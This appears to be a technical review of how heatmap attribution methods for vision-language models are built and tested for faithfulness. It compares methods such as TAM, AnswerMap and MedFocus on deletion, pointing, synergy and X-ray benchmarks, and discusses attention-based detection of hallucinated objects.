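For Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO captions, a combined score for highlighting named objects and leaving words such as "the" blank rose from 39.1 with TAM to 44.5 with the subtraction. Most of the gain came from leaving maps blank for words that refer to nothing visible, which improved from 68.4% to 91.6%. Overlap with objects rose only from 27.4% to 29.4%. The subtraction also removed 58% of the evidence inside the outlines of real objects, compared with 83% of the evidence outside them.

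The method takes 1.9 seconds per sample, compared with 1.6 for TAM. It hides no part of the image and reads its scores from inside the model, so it doesn't test what a word depends on. Liang and colleagues checked its maps afterwards with fixed-prefix scoring. Hiding the top 30% of pixels lowered the log-probability of object words by 2.40 on average, compared with 2.18 for TAM's maps. A typical word's probability fell to about 9% of its original value, compared with 11% for TAM. The highlighted regions do matter to the words, but the method's cleaner maps are only slightly better than TAM's at finding them, and the check covered only words that matched real objects.

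### Asking about one strip at a time

AnswerMap, the most recent of these methods, works on closed models too. The researchers, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and Edge Hill University, cut the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical strips. They show the model each strip alone and ask whether a given thing is in it. The model does not have to write an explanation. The method only needs the scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ for the first token of its answer, which it turns into a probability:

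$$p = \frac{\exp z_{\text{yes}}}{\exp z_{\text{yes}} + \exp z_{\text{no}}}$$

The score for the cell where row $i$ crosses column $j$ is the product of the two probabilities, $M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$, so a cell is bright only if the model gives "yes" a high probability for both strips. The full grid is the outer product of the row and column probabilities. The method needs $2K$ questions for $K^2$ cells, so an 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion. On a 4-billion-parameter model, one map took 0.4 seconds instead of 1.8. The researchers also ran the method on GPT-6-sol, a closed OpenAI model whose programming interface provided the necessary probabilities.

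Thinner strips don't keep improving the map, because the model needs some context to recognise anything. The map agreed best with where the model itself pointed when there were 6 strips in each direction, and the agreement almost disappeared with 40. Multiplying maps from two coarse grids whose borders fall in different places, such as 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, is a better use of the runs and also takes 16 of them.

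The shortcut fails when the thing appears in two places that share neither a row nor a column. Suppose there is one dog in the top left corner of a photograph and another in the bottom right. With four strips each way, the model might give 0.9 to the strips that contain a dog and 0.1 to the others:

| | Column 1 (0.9) | Column 2 (0.1) | Column 3 (0.1) | Column 4 (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1 (0.9)** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
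| **Row 2 (0.1)** | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| **Row 3 (0.1)** | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| **Row 4 (0.9)** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

All four corners are equally bright, but the top right and bottom left are empty. The model's answers indicate that rows 1 and 4 and columns 1 and 4 contain a dog, but not which row goes with which column. Multiplying several grids doesn't help, since the result is still one set of row scores times one set of column scores. Two dogs side by side cause no false peaks. A user could find out which corners contain dogs by showing the model each bright corner separately, which would take four more questions.

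Even a map without false peaks doesn't directly explain the description, because the model had different inputs when it wrote it. It wrote "fork" after seeing the whole photograph and the words "a man eating with a". To make the map, it sees one strip of the photograph at a time and answers a question that already names the fork. The researchers regard this as a strength, because the question is worded the same way for every strip, so the language prior can brighten or darken the whole map but can't move the bright spot. For the same reason, the map can't show what the prior contributed to the original sentence, since it would be identical if the model had never mentioned a fork.

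Suppose the photograph has no fork and the model wrote the word because of the raised hand. Shown the strip with the hand, the model may well answer that it contains no fork. The map would then be dark everywhere, which is a useful warning about the word but doesn't reveal that the hand led to it. If a fork is half hidden under a napkin, the map may mark it correctly, although the model would have written "fork" after "eating with a" even if the fork hadn't been there.

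The researchers found evidence of this gap in question answering. AnswerMap did well in their two tests of faithfulness, one of which deleted the brightest cells and asked the question again. But the brightness of the map's peak did not predict whether the model had needed the image to answer (AUC 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). A model can recognise something in a picture and still get its answer from elsewhere. To find out whether it wrote "fork" because of the fork under the napkin, a researcher has to hide that fork in the image and score the word again in the original sentence.

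## How can we test whether a heatmap is faithful to the model?

Different methods often produce different heatmaps for the same word. Nobody can directly observe what the model relied on, so researchers use indirect tests to compare the maps. On each of these tests, an unfaithful map can sometimes score well or a faithful one poorly.

### Comparing the map with the object

The simplest tests compare a map with an object that people have marked in the photograph. In the pointing game, a researcher takes the brightest point of the map for "dog" and counts a hit if it falls on the dog. The score is the share of hits. Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with TAM in this way. The other common measure, which Lu and colleagues used for attention maps, is intersection over union (IoU). It takes the part of the map above some threshold and divides the area it shares with the marked object by the total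 area the two cover.

Pointing scores need a baseline, because photographers tend to put things in the middle. *AnswerMap* gives one for CAVE, a collection of photographs with something odd in them. A location computed from the model's attention fell inside the annotated region 57.2% of the time, slightly less often than the centre of the image (58.1%) but more often than a random point (24.3%).

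IoU depends heavily on the threshold. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* kept roughly the brightest tenth of each map and turned it into boxes. With this threshold, Integrated Gradients had an average IoU of 13.2% with regions that experts had marked. After the researchers tuned the threshold on 144 separate questions, the average rose to 26.4%.

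Attention rollout highlights very little for any word, so it scored 96.5% when Li and colleagues tested whether maps were blank for words such as "the", but only 5.7% on overlap with objects. They therefore combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

Even with good baselines and thresholds, these tests measure plausibility, meaning how well a heatmap matches what people expect it to highlight. If a model wrote "surfboard" because of the waves, a faithful heatmap would highlight the waves and score badly.

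### Removing what the map marks

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the marked regions affect the output. Let $I_k$ be the top fraction $k$ of the image according to the map, $I_\emptyset$ a blurred copy of the image, and $f$ the probability of the word. The scores are the areas under two curves:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \int_0^1 f(I \setminus I_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \int_0^1 f(I_\emptyset \cup I_k)\, dk$$

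A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Here are invented deletion curves for two words, each with a good map and with the same map in reverse order:

| Share of the image removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", good map | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| "dog", reversed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
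| "fork", good map | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| "fork", reversed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The test easily separates the two maps for "dog". For "fork", which barely depends on the picture, the scores of the best and worst maps differ by only 0.08, and even the best one scores poorly compared with the good map for "dog". An average score over many words therefore reflects both the quality of the maps and how much the words depended on the image.

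Yuan and colleagues deal with this by rescaling each curve to run from 1 for the original image to 0 for the fully blurred one. The two maps for "fork" would then score about 0.13 and 0.88. The drawback is that a fluctuation of 0.01 in the probability of "fork" now covers a tenth of the range. They also replace each point on a deletion curve with the lowest value so far, so one accidental dip can lower the rest of the curve.

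The curves use only the order of the regions, so a map that gives the hand 100 and the plate 1 scores the same as one that gives them 51 and 50. Yuan and colleagues therefore report a second measure that penalizes a map when a region's share of the total attribution doesn't match the change that region causes. The two measures can rank methods differently. On MMStar, a set of questions chosen to require the image, AttnLRP scored higher than attention rollout on ordinary insertion (0.563 to 0.539), but rollout scored slightly higher on the second measure (0.399 to 0.392).

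### What if the model writes something else?

Li and colleagues reject deletion tests for VLMs because the model may write a different sentence when part of the picture is missing. The word "dog" may disappear or follow different words, leaving nothing comparable to measure. They also object to the computation needed to rerun the model for every token and region.

Fixed-prefix scoring avoids most of these problems because the sentence stays the same and one run scores every word. Liang and colleagues used it on captions for COCO photographs to test TAM, their own refinement of TAM, and the raw activation map that TAM starts from. For InternVL2.5-8B, removing the top 10% of pixels lowered the log-probability of an object word by an average of 1.07 with TAM's map and 0.12 with the raw map. This means a typical word kept about a third of its probability with TAM's map and almost nine tenths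 with the raw map. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the difference was small (0.94 with TAM's map and 0.87 with the raw map). These results give some support to TAM, the method Li and colleagues proposed, even though they dismissed this kind of test. However, the comparison covers only three related methods and doesn't include removing random regions.

Holding the text fixed creates its own problem, because the model has to continue a sentence it might never have started. With the hand and plate removed, it has to continue "a man eating with a" for a photograph that no longer shows anyone eating.

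### Are the altered images too strange?

VLMs learn from ordinary images, which rarely have a grey patch in place of an object. If hiding the plate lowers the probability of "fork", the model may have been using the plate as evidence, or the unfamiliar image may have disrupted its processing in general. This problem is especially serious for insertion, which starts from an almost entirely blurred image.

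Researchers try to limit how much the masking itself affects the result. Liang and colleagues report results after removing 10%, 20% and 30% of the image, because very large masks would dominate the outcome. Others fill the removed areas with heavy blur, since solid black can cause erratic behaviour inside the model.

A better safeguard is to remove a random region of the same size for comparison. In the deletion test of *AnswerMap*, greying out the marked eighth of the image changed 53.4% of the answers to TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, while greying out a random eighth changed 8.2%. With blur, the figures were 54.0% and 8.7%. If the holes themselves were causing the changes, the random ones should have changed more answers than they did. The control isn't perfect, because a hole in the busiest part of a photograph may be more disruptive than one in the sky, whether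 or not the model needed what was there.

### Scrambling the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed another check for image classifiers that needs neither marked objects nor altered images. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, for example layer by layer from the output down, and made the map again. If the map for "dog" hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the network learned in training. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which Cornia and colleagues later applied to captioning models, failed because it kept producing much the same outline of the edges in the picture.

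To use the check on a VLM, a researcher would have to keep "fork" as the target word, because a scrambled model writes gibberish. A method that fails the check has a serious fault, but passing proves little, since a method that drew a new random map every time would also pass.

The controls in *AnswerMap* follow similar logic but change the image instead of the weights. A map made from a blank image was flat, and a map made from another example's photograph agreed with the original photograph no better than chance. The locations in the map therefore come from the image, not the wording of the question.

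### When the words are enough

*Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) describes the extreme case of the flat curve for "fork", in which the text alone is enough for a model to give its answer with probability 1. Even a perfect map of the visual evidence would then get a deletion score of 1, the worst possible, because removing that evidence leaves the probability at 1. Insertion would give every map a perfect score, including a random one, because the probability is already 1 before any of the image appears.

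Ky and colleagues illustrate this with questions such as "Is there a tennis racket?", using a box that people had drawn around the object as the heatmap. The deletion curve stayed nearly flat, and they conclude that the test penalises a perfect explanation. But if the model never used the racket, the box is plausible but unfaithful, and the low score is correct. The curve alone can't show whether the model ignored the racket or could draw on both the racket and the text.

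Flat curves occur in practice. Ky and colleagues tested eight methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B using RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a photograph. They subtracted each method's deletion score from its insertion score. All eight differences were between −0.003 and 0.007, and random maps got −0.002. The test couldn't distinguish any method from chance on this model and dataset.

Ky and colleagues also ranked the methods twice, once by removing parts of the image and once by removing words of the question. Over all the data, the two rankings were unrelated (Kendall's τ of −0.06, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). They treat this as a breakdown of the tests, but it is weaker evidence than the flat curves, because a method could be good at ranking image patches and bad at ranking words.

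Their alternative measures how much the marked patches and the marked words work together. With $q_k$ for the top fraction $k$ of the words in the question $q$, the score at one step of deletion is

$$\mathrm{syn}_{\mathrm{del}}(k) = f(I \setminus I_k,\, q \setminus q_k) - f(I \setminus I_k,\, q) - f(I,\, q \setminus q_k) + f(I,\, q)$$

A matching formula covers insertion, and the final score, synergistic faithfulness, averages both over all steps. Here are three invented cases for the probability of an answer:

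| | Model needs both | Words are enough | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Marked patches hidden | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Marked words hidden | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both hidden | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 |

In the first case, the calculation is 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.5. Hiding either part does almost as much damage as hiding both, so the two depend on each other. In the second case, the score is 0 whichever region the map highlights. This is reasonable because the image made no difference, and the question gives no reason to prefer one visual map over another.

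In the third case, where the picture and the words are each sufficient, the new score also ranks the better explanation lower. A map that finds exactly the right patches and words scores −0.8, while a poor map that has not yet hidden anything important scores 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9 = 0. The score works as intended only when the model has to combine the picture and the words, so the choice of questions matters a great deal. Ky and colleagues chose three datasets designed to limit answers from text alone.

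The score approximates the Shapley interaction index, which averages this kind of difference over every combination of the other patches and words. On 200 examples, with the inputs grouped to make the full calculation possible, the score and the index had a rank correlation of 0.92. The approximation took 11 seconds per example, and the full calculation took 281.

Ky and colleagues then compared eight methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a small InternVL model with 2 billion parameters. These are the average gains over a random map, after a statistical adjustment for differences between datasets, models and questions:

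| Method | Gain over random |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.028 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.026 |
| Input × gradient | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.008 |

The two methods designed for VLMs, LLaVA-CAM and TAM, came last. Ky and colleagues suspect that these methods behave like object detectors, marking what a person expects to see. The differences are statistically clear but small. A random map already scored 0.073, and scores for individual questions varied by more than 0.1 around their average. The measure can therefore rank methods over thousands of questions, but it can't show whether a particular map is good.

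Rollout's second place is also odd, since it gives the same map whether the model answers "yes" or "no". The score depends on how a method ranks both the question's words and the image patches, so a method can score well without producing the best heatmap. When Ky and colleagues removed only parts of the image, rollout scored 0.141 for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE, while AttnLRP, which ranked first overall, scored 0.013. LLaVA-CAM and TAM scored below zero, meaning that the regions they ranked lowest mattered more than those they ranked highest.

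The set-up disadvantaged some methods. TAM looks for patches that resemble the generated word, but the answers were "yes", "no" or a letter such as "B", and few patches of a photograph resemble "B". Integrated Gradients used only five steps between the blank and the real image, compared with 36 in the chest X-ray paper. AttnLRP ran without a rule its designers recommend for vision encoders, because the rule caused numerical errors, so its true rank may be higher.

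Ky and colleagues deliberately left out captions. If the prompt is always "Describe this image", its words do not distinguish one photograph from another, and the visual evidence has little to interact with. They also excluded EAGLE and the optimised mask of Xing and colleagues, since neither scores words.

### X-rays with a verified region

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* takes a more direct approach. The researchers looked for cases in which they could show that a model's answer depended on a known region, then checked whether attribution methods found it. They started with three datasets of chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and turned each finding into a question of the form "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" (Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.) They kept a question for a given model only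 if it passed three steps:

1. The model answers correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image-editing model for X-rays, repaints the marked region without the finding, and the answer flips.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the region, in two versions, and the answer stays the same both times.

The second step removes models that answer "yes" regardless, which would otherwise look excellent because every question is about a finding that is present. The third guards against models that change their answer after any edit. Gemma3-4B, an open model from Google, answered 85% of the questions from one dataset, ImaGenome, correctly when it had to reply at once, but only 3% of the questions passed all three steps. A benchmark that treated the experts' boxes as the truth for every correct answer would have penalised faithful maps in many of these cases.

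The 6,170 questions, six models and two ways of answering (immediately or after step-by-step reasoning) made about 74,000 combinations. The final benchmark, MedGround-Bench, contains 3,940 of them, roughly 5%.

None of the 11 existing methods reliably found the verified regions. The highest IoU among them on ImaGenome was 39.2%, for attention weighted by gradients. Its boxes covered almost all of the marked area (99.9% recall), but most of what they covered lay outside it (39.3% precision). A box around the whole image would score about the same if the marked regions filled about 39% of the picture, because its recall is always 100% and its IoU and precision both equal the regions' share of the image. The other two datasets show the same pattern, with full recall and identical IoU and precision (22.7% on PadChest-GR and 7.7% on VinDr-CXR). The best existing score on ImaGenome therefore probably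 came from a method that highlighted nearly everything, which gives a radiologist no useful information.

MedFocus, the researchers' own method, did better. It outlines 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the heart, blacks out a box around each one or around a few preset combinations, and measures how much the probability of the original answer falls. It uses the box with the largest effect as the explanation. The method's IoU was 54.3% on ImaGenome, 33.0% on PadChest-GR and 14.9% on VinDr-CXR.

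MedFocus did best on ImaGenome, where it has some advantages. Its list of regions comes from that dataset, and when no region has much effect, it returns the whole image, which is a strong guess there. On VinDr-CXR, where the marked findings are much smaller, its lead over simple occlusion was only 1.2 points, and occlusion had higher precision.

One experiment addresses the worry about strange images. When the researchers replaced the black boxes in MedFocus with realistic RadEdit repainting, the average IoU fell from 37.9% to 32.3%, even though RadEdit had helped select the benchmark's cases. Realistic edits are evidently not always better for finding evidence.

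The benchmark has limits even for X-rays. The three steps show that a region was necessary for the answer, but the model may have used other evidence too, and a heatmap that marks that evidence loses points. The benchmark also covers only correct answers, so it can't show how the methods behave when a model reports a finding that isn't there.

### Pointing and deleting

*AnswerMap* proposes two tests that don't need anyone to mark the right region. In the first, the model has to point to a described object, such as a particular truck, and the test checks whether the map is bright there. The score is the probability that the map ranks the cell the model pointed to above a random one, so 0.5 is chance. On 800 examples with Qwen3-VL-4B, AnswerMap's 8 × 8 map scored 0.82, compared with 0.69 for TAM, 0.66 for attention weighted by gradients, 0.65 for occlusion and 0.38 for attention from the best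 layer.

This test checks whether two outputs of the model agree, but it doesn't show what would lead the model to write "truck" in a description. The test also favors AnswerMap, which makes its map by asking the model whether the object is in each strip, because asking the model to point to the object is nearly the same question.

The second is a deletion test. The researchers divided each image into 64 cells, greyed out the eight that a map ranked highest, and asked the model the question again. They counted how often a correct answer changed. On TextVQA, the figures were 53% for AnswerMap, 49% for occlusion, 37% for attention weighted by gradients, 33% for TAM, 19% for attention from the best layer and 8% for a random region. Li and colleagues' objection applies to this test, since the model writes a new answer each time, but it is easy to see whether an answer of a word or two has changed.

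TextVQA is a favourable case for deletion. If the question is what number a player has on their shirt, a model usually can't infer the answer from the rest of the photograph or from its language prior. On GQA, where the questions are about objects and their relations, deleting the region marked by AnswerMap changed only 22% of the answers, compared with 18% for occlusion. Attention from the best layer did worse than random on GQA, changing 3.0% of answers compared with 4.5%. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is also not robust, since on TextVQA it was less than one percentage point for each of the three other models tested.

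### The rankings conflict

These results put the same methods in very different orders. The first column below gives the overlap with objects in COCO photographs that Li and colleagues measured, and the others come from the three evaluations described above. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Overlap with objects | Synergy, gain over random | TextVQA answers changed | IoU on ImaGenome |
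|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 27.4% | 0.008 | 33.2% | – |
| Grad-CAM | 21.2% | 0.011 | – | 34.5% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 9.9% | 0.029 | – | 5.7% |
| Attention rollout | 5.7% | 0.028 | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 1.3% | 0.026 | 36.8% | 39.2% |
| Occlusion | – | – | 48.8% | 22.2% |

TAM ranks first on overlap and last on synergy. Rollout comes close to first on synergy, barely beats random deletion on TextVQA, and ranks last on X-rays. Attention weighted by gradients scores 1.3% in one column and ranks first in another. Some of this variation arises because the papers use different variants of relevance propagation and gradient weighting, different layers, and different models and tasks. Even so, readers would choose different methods depending on which column they saw.

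New methods also tend to come first in the evaluations in the papers that introduce them. TAM came first on the measures that Li and colleagues designed, and Liang and colleagues' refinement then beat it on the same measures. MedFocus came first on MedGround-Bench, AnswerMap came first on its two tests, and VTRACE beat all seven of its competitors. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers who think an explanation should predict the effect of deleting a region will build both a method and a test around that idea. Ky and colleagues' ranking is more neutral because it didn't include a method of their own, though they did design the score.

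Comparisons between older methods are more informative because the researchers have less at stake, but even these don't settle much. Yuan and colleagues found that AttnLRP beat rollout on deletion in all six of their benchmarks when they blurred only the image, but on insertion each method did better in three.

A few findings are more reliable. TAM's results show that how well a heatmap covers the object is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Occlusion did well in both evaluations that included it. On TextVQA, this is partly because occlusion and the test both hide cells. But on the X-rays, the verified regions came from a different kind of edit, and occlusion still had the highest precision of the 11 existing methods on all three datasets. Removing the regions that the better methods mark changes answers several times as often as removing random regions, so these methods find regions that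 affect the answer.

It is less clear how far these results apply to descriptions. Most of the tests used answers of a few words, often just "yes" or a letter, from open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues scored long passages of reasoning, but these were responses to questions. Liang and colleagues tested captions, but only the words that matched an object in the photograph.

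An average score on a benchmark is also weak evidence about one map for one word. A developer can check the map for "fork" with a small deletion test, hiding the marked region and then several random regions of the same size, one at a time, and measuring the probability of "fork" each time with the sentence unchanged. If the probability drops much only when the marked region is hidden, that region mattered to the model's prediction of "fork".

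## Can a heatmap tell a correct word from an invented one?

A deletion test can show that the man's raised hand made "fork" more likely, but a person checking the description wants to know whether the photograph contains a fork. A heatmap can help only if the maps for correct words look different from the maps for wrong ones.

It would be convenient if models relied on the right region when they were right and on the wrong region when they were wrong. In fact all four combinations occur. Xing and colleagues found an example of each when they asked LLaVA-1.5 to count things in photographs. For an imaginary photograph of three birds on a wire above a fence, the four cases might look like this:

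| | Correct answer ("three") | Wrong answer ("four") |
|---|---|---|
| **Map marks the birds** | The model found the birds and counted them correctly | The model found the birds and miscounted |
| **Map marks the fence** | The model guessed, or used some other clue | The model counted fence posts |

A reader who accepts answers with sensible maps and rejects those with odd ones will accept the miscount in the top right and reject the correct "three" in the bottom left.

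How often each case occurs depends on the type of question. Xing and colleagues judged 100 samples by hand and found that plausible regions often came with wrong answers to spatial and reasoning questions, but mostly with correct answers to questions about the whole scene. LLaVA-OneVision, a model that processes images at several resolutions, had more plausible regions than the other models on most types of question, but this did not reliably make it more accurate.

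A map is most useful in the bottom right case. When LLaVA-OneVision gave the colour of a flower as yellow, the map marked the pistil in the middle rather than the petals. Anyone looking at the map can see at once what went wrong.

Invented objects are hard to place in the table because they have no correct region for the map to mark or miss. If the model invents a fork, any bright spot for "fork" is in the wrong place. The map shows a person where to check, but they can only find the error by looking at that part of the image and seeing no fork there.

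### Sharp maps and correct answers

People may also judge a map by its shape, since one compact bright area looks more convincing than scattered spots. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether shape predicts correctness in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the attention over all heads and all tokens of the answer, and scaled it so that the shares of the patches add up to one. With $m_s$ for the share of patch $s$, the spatial entropy is

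$$H = -\sum_{s} m_s \log m_s$$

The first measure is 0 when all the attention is on one patch and rises as the attention spreads out. The second, fragmentation, is the number of separate clusters formed by the most attended patches, minus one, so a single compact cluster scores 0.

They pooled 3,090 samples: 1,000 questions about whether an object is present, 2,000 about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended ones. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for fragmentation (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy. Pooling doesn't seem to have hidden opposite trends in different models, because on the object questions the shape of the attention predicted correctness no better than chance in any of the three models.

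When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. This suggests that the models used those patches, but masking a random 30% might also lower accuracy, so the result would be more informative with that comparison. Even with it, the drop wouldn't show that the models interpreted the patches correctly.

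Other signals did much better. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, using questions with known answers, to predict whether a new answer is correct. Self-consistency needs no training. The researcher samples ten answers to the same question and measures how many agree. These are the AUCs on the object questions, which come from a benchmark called POPE (0.5 is chance):

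| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The probe isn't the best method in every test. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, PaliGemma's plain confidence scored 0.892 and the probe scored 0.795. A probe also needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and it outputs a single number, which doesn't identify any part of the picture.

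The correlation of 0.001 concerns how concentrated the attention was and doesn't account for where it fell. In one example from Mann and colleagues, PaliGemma wrongly answered "no" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed one compact spot with an entropy of 0.321, which by their formula is as concentrated as attention spread evenly over about 1.4 patches. That is very small for a dog, and the spot could be an attention sink. Their result is therefore good evidence against trusting a map because it is sharp, but weaker evidence about maps that mark the right object.

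*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations on the same 3,090 samples. The two papers share most of their researchers and should count as one piece of evidence.

### Right evidence, wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence in the image. They compared the attention on patches inside and outside the boxes, separately for correct and wrong answers. In the deeper layers of models from several families, the evidence received much more attention than the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong.

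In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model attended to the right place but made up a connection between "logitech" and "nano receiver". They suspect the two terms often appeared together in its training text. A person looking at the heatmap would see the correct evidence marked and have no reason to doubt the answer.

They then used about 100 labelled examples to pick the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the boxes. For each new question, they averaged the maps from those layers, removed isolated bright patches, smoothed the result, darkened the parts of the image that received little attention, and gave the model the altered image. Across eight models and four sets of questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 5.7 points on average.

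LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, from 38.5% to 49.6%, but this isn't evidence that it had found the right region, because its images were highlighted using attention from Qwen2.5-VL. Liu and colleagues did this for all four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models because they had memory problems when extracting those models' own attention. The other four models used their own attention and gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points, which suggests that they had located evidence without fully using it. All four sets of questions involve reading text in documents, receipts, infographics or photographs, where the evidence is usually small and in one place. A description of a whole scene may not have such a clear target.

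In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a task closer to description: saying what had changed between two nearly identical photographs. In the benchmark's 3,000 pairs, an object has a new colour, has moved or has disappeared. On pairs with several changes, GLM-4.5V, an open model, detected a difference 92.5% of the time, but it scored only 58.3% on a measure of how well its written reasoning matched the real differences.

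Lv and colleagues use attention maps and Token Activation Maps to describe two kinds of failure. In "perceptual blindness", the model pays almost no attention to the part that changed and guesses. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", it attends to the right part but describes the wrong change. The benchmark scores only the text, so it can't separate the two. A reader might catch the first kind because the map is dark where the change is, but the map for the second kind looks like the map of a correct answer.

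### A signal that the heatmap leaves out

Despite these results, there is strong evidence that attention contains useful information about errors, though it comes from free captions rather than question answering. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4,000 object mentions from captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and automatically labelled each one as real or invented. For each mention, they recorded the total attention from each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to the image, and each head's attention to the first text token, which is an attention sink. Adding three measures of confidence gave 2,051 numbers per mention.

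They trained a logistic regression to turn these numbers into a risk score. If $\phi$ is the list of numbers, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant, the score is

$$r = \sigma(w \cdot \phi + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A penalty during training set many of the weights to zero. The score separated real objects from invented ones with an AUC of 0.935. Across six model configurations, each with its own trained detector, the AUC was between 0.927 and 0.939. For LLaVA-1.5, the average image attention over all heads reached 0.811, the best single head 0.826 and confidence 0.704.

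A masking experiment helps explain why the heads need separate weights. Yang and colleagues took 180 correct mentions and compared hiding the object in the photograph with hiding an equally large area elsewhere, keeping the caption the same. In one head in the last layer, attention to the image fell from 0.264 to 0.206, and most of the difference went to the sink, which rose from 0.488 to 0.534. In a head halfway through the network, attention to the sink fell by 0.127, and most of that shifted to the object word and the text just before it. They interpret the second kind of head as one that continues the sentence when the picture offers no support.

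The two effects largely cancel in an average over all heads. Attention to the sink was higher for invented objects in 455 heads and lower in 569, and the average had an AUC of 0.504, which is practically chance. A detector can use both effects by giving some heads positive weights and others negative weights.

This removes most of the apparent conflict with Mann and colleagues, who averaged over the heads before measuring the shape of the attention. A classifier they trained on attention features from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 did reach an AUC of 0.725. They also included every kind of wrong answer, such as miscounts, while Yang and colleagues looked only for invented objects. A miscount of real birds may not show up as missing visual support, because the birds are in the image.

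A heatmap would not show any of this. The detector's image features are totals over all patches, so its score doesn't depend on which patches a head attended to. A heatmap shows only the locations, and scaling the colours to the brightest patch removes the total. Two heads that give 26% and 21% of their attention to the image will have identical heatmaps if they divide it among the patches in the same proportions.

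Part of the detector's success may come from simpler patterns. Some objects are invented more often than others, and invented objects are more common at some positions in a caption. Object and position alone gave an AUC of 0.794. Among mentions matched on both, the detector still reached 0.882, so these two patterns don't fully explain its success.

The detector can also correct captions as the model writes them. When an object's score exceeds a threshold, the method goes back to just before the word, blocks it and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that about 90% of real objects would pass. Invented objects then fell from 15.4% to 9.7% of object mentions, and the captions stayed about 100 words long.

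A stricter threshold, which let only 70% of real objects pass, cut the share to 4.6%. But on a second benchmark, AMBER, the captions then mentioned 38.2% of the objects they should have, down from 51.0%. The gains were also smaller on new kinds of photographs. When the same detector was tested without retraining on 4,500 images with a wider range of objects, the share of captions that named an object known to be absent fell from 8.9% to 7.9% at the looser threshold.

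### When the height of the peak means something

Some heatmaps keep their absolute scale. *AnswerMap* multiplies the model's "yes" probabilities for strips of the image to get each score, so a peak of 0.8 means the same in every map unless someone rescales the colours.

On the full POPE benchmark, the model answered "yes, the object is there" 4,006 times, and 223 of these answers were wrong. Heatmap peaks were generally lower for the wrong answers, and peak height separated them from the correct ones with an AUC of 0.833. Unlike a trained detector, the method needs no labelled examples. It checks each answer by showing the same model the picture again, one strip at a time.

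When errors are rare, a detector with an AUC of 0.833 can still produce mostly false alarms. A typical threshold for that AUC would catch 75% of the wrong answers and falsely flag 25% of the correct ones. It would flag about 167 wrong answers and about 946 correct ones, so roughly six out of seven warnings would be false. That could be acceptable if a warning just makes a person look again, but not if software deletes every flagged word.

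The researchers also hid the brightest region of the map and asked the question again. This table gives the share of "yes" answers that changed:

| | Map's region hidden | Random region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Object really present | 41.0% | 1.4% |
| Object invented | 69.5% | 11.2% |

The invented objects depended on their marked regions more than the real ones did. This may be partly because the model had less confidence in its wrong answers, since hiding a random region also changed them eight times as often as its correct ones. A deletion test would give the maps of invented objects the better score, so a user who took a large drop as a sign that the word was correct would be misled.

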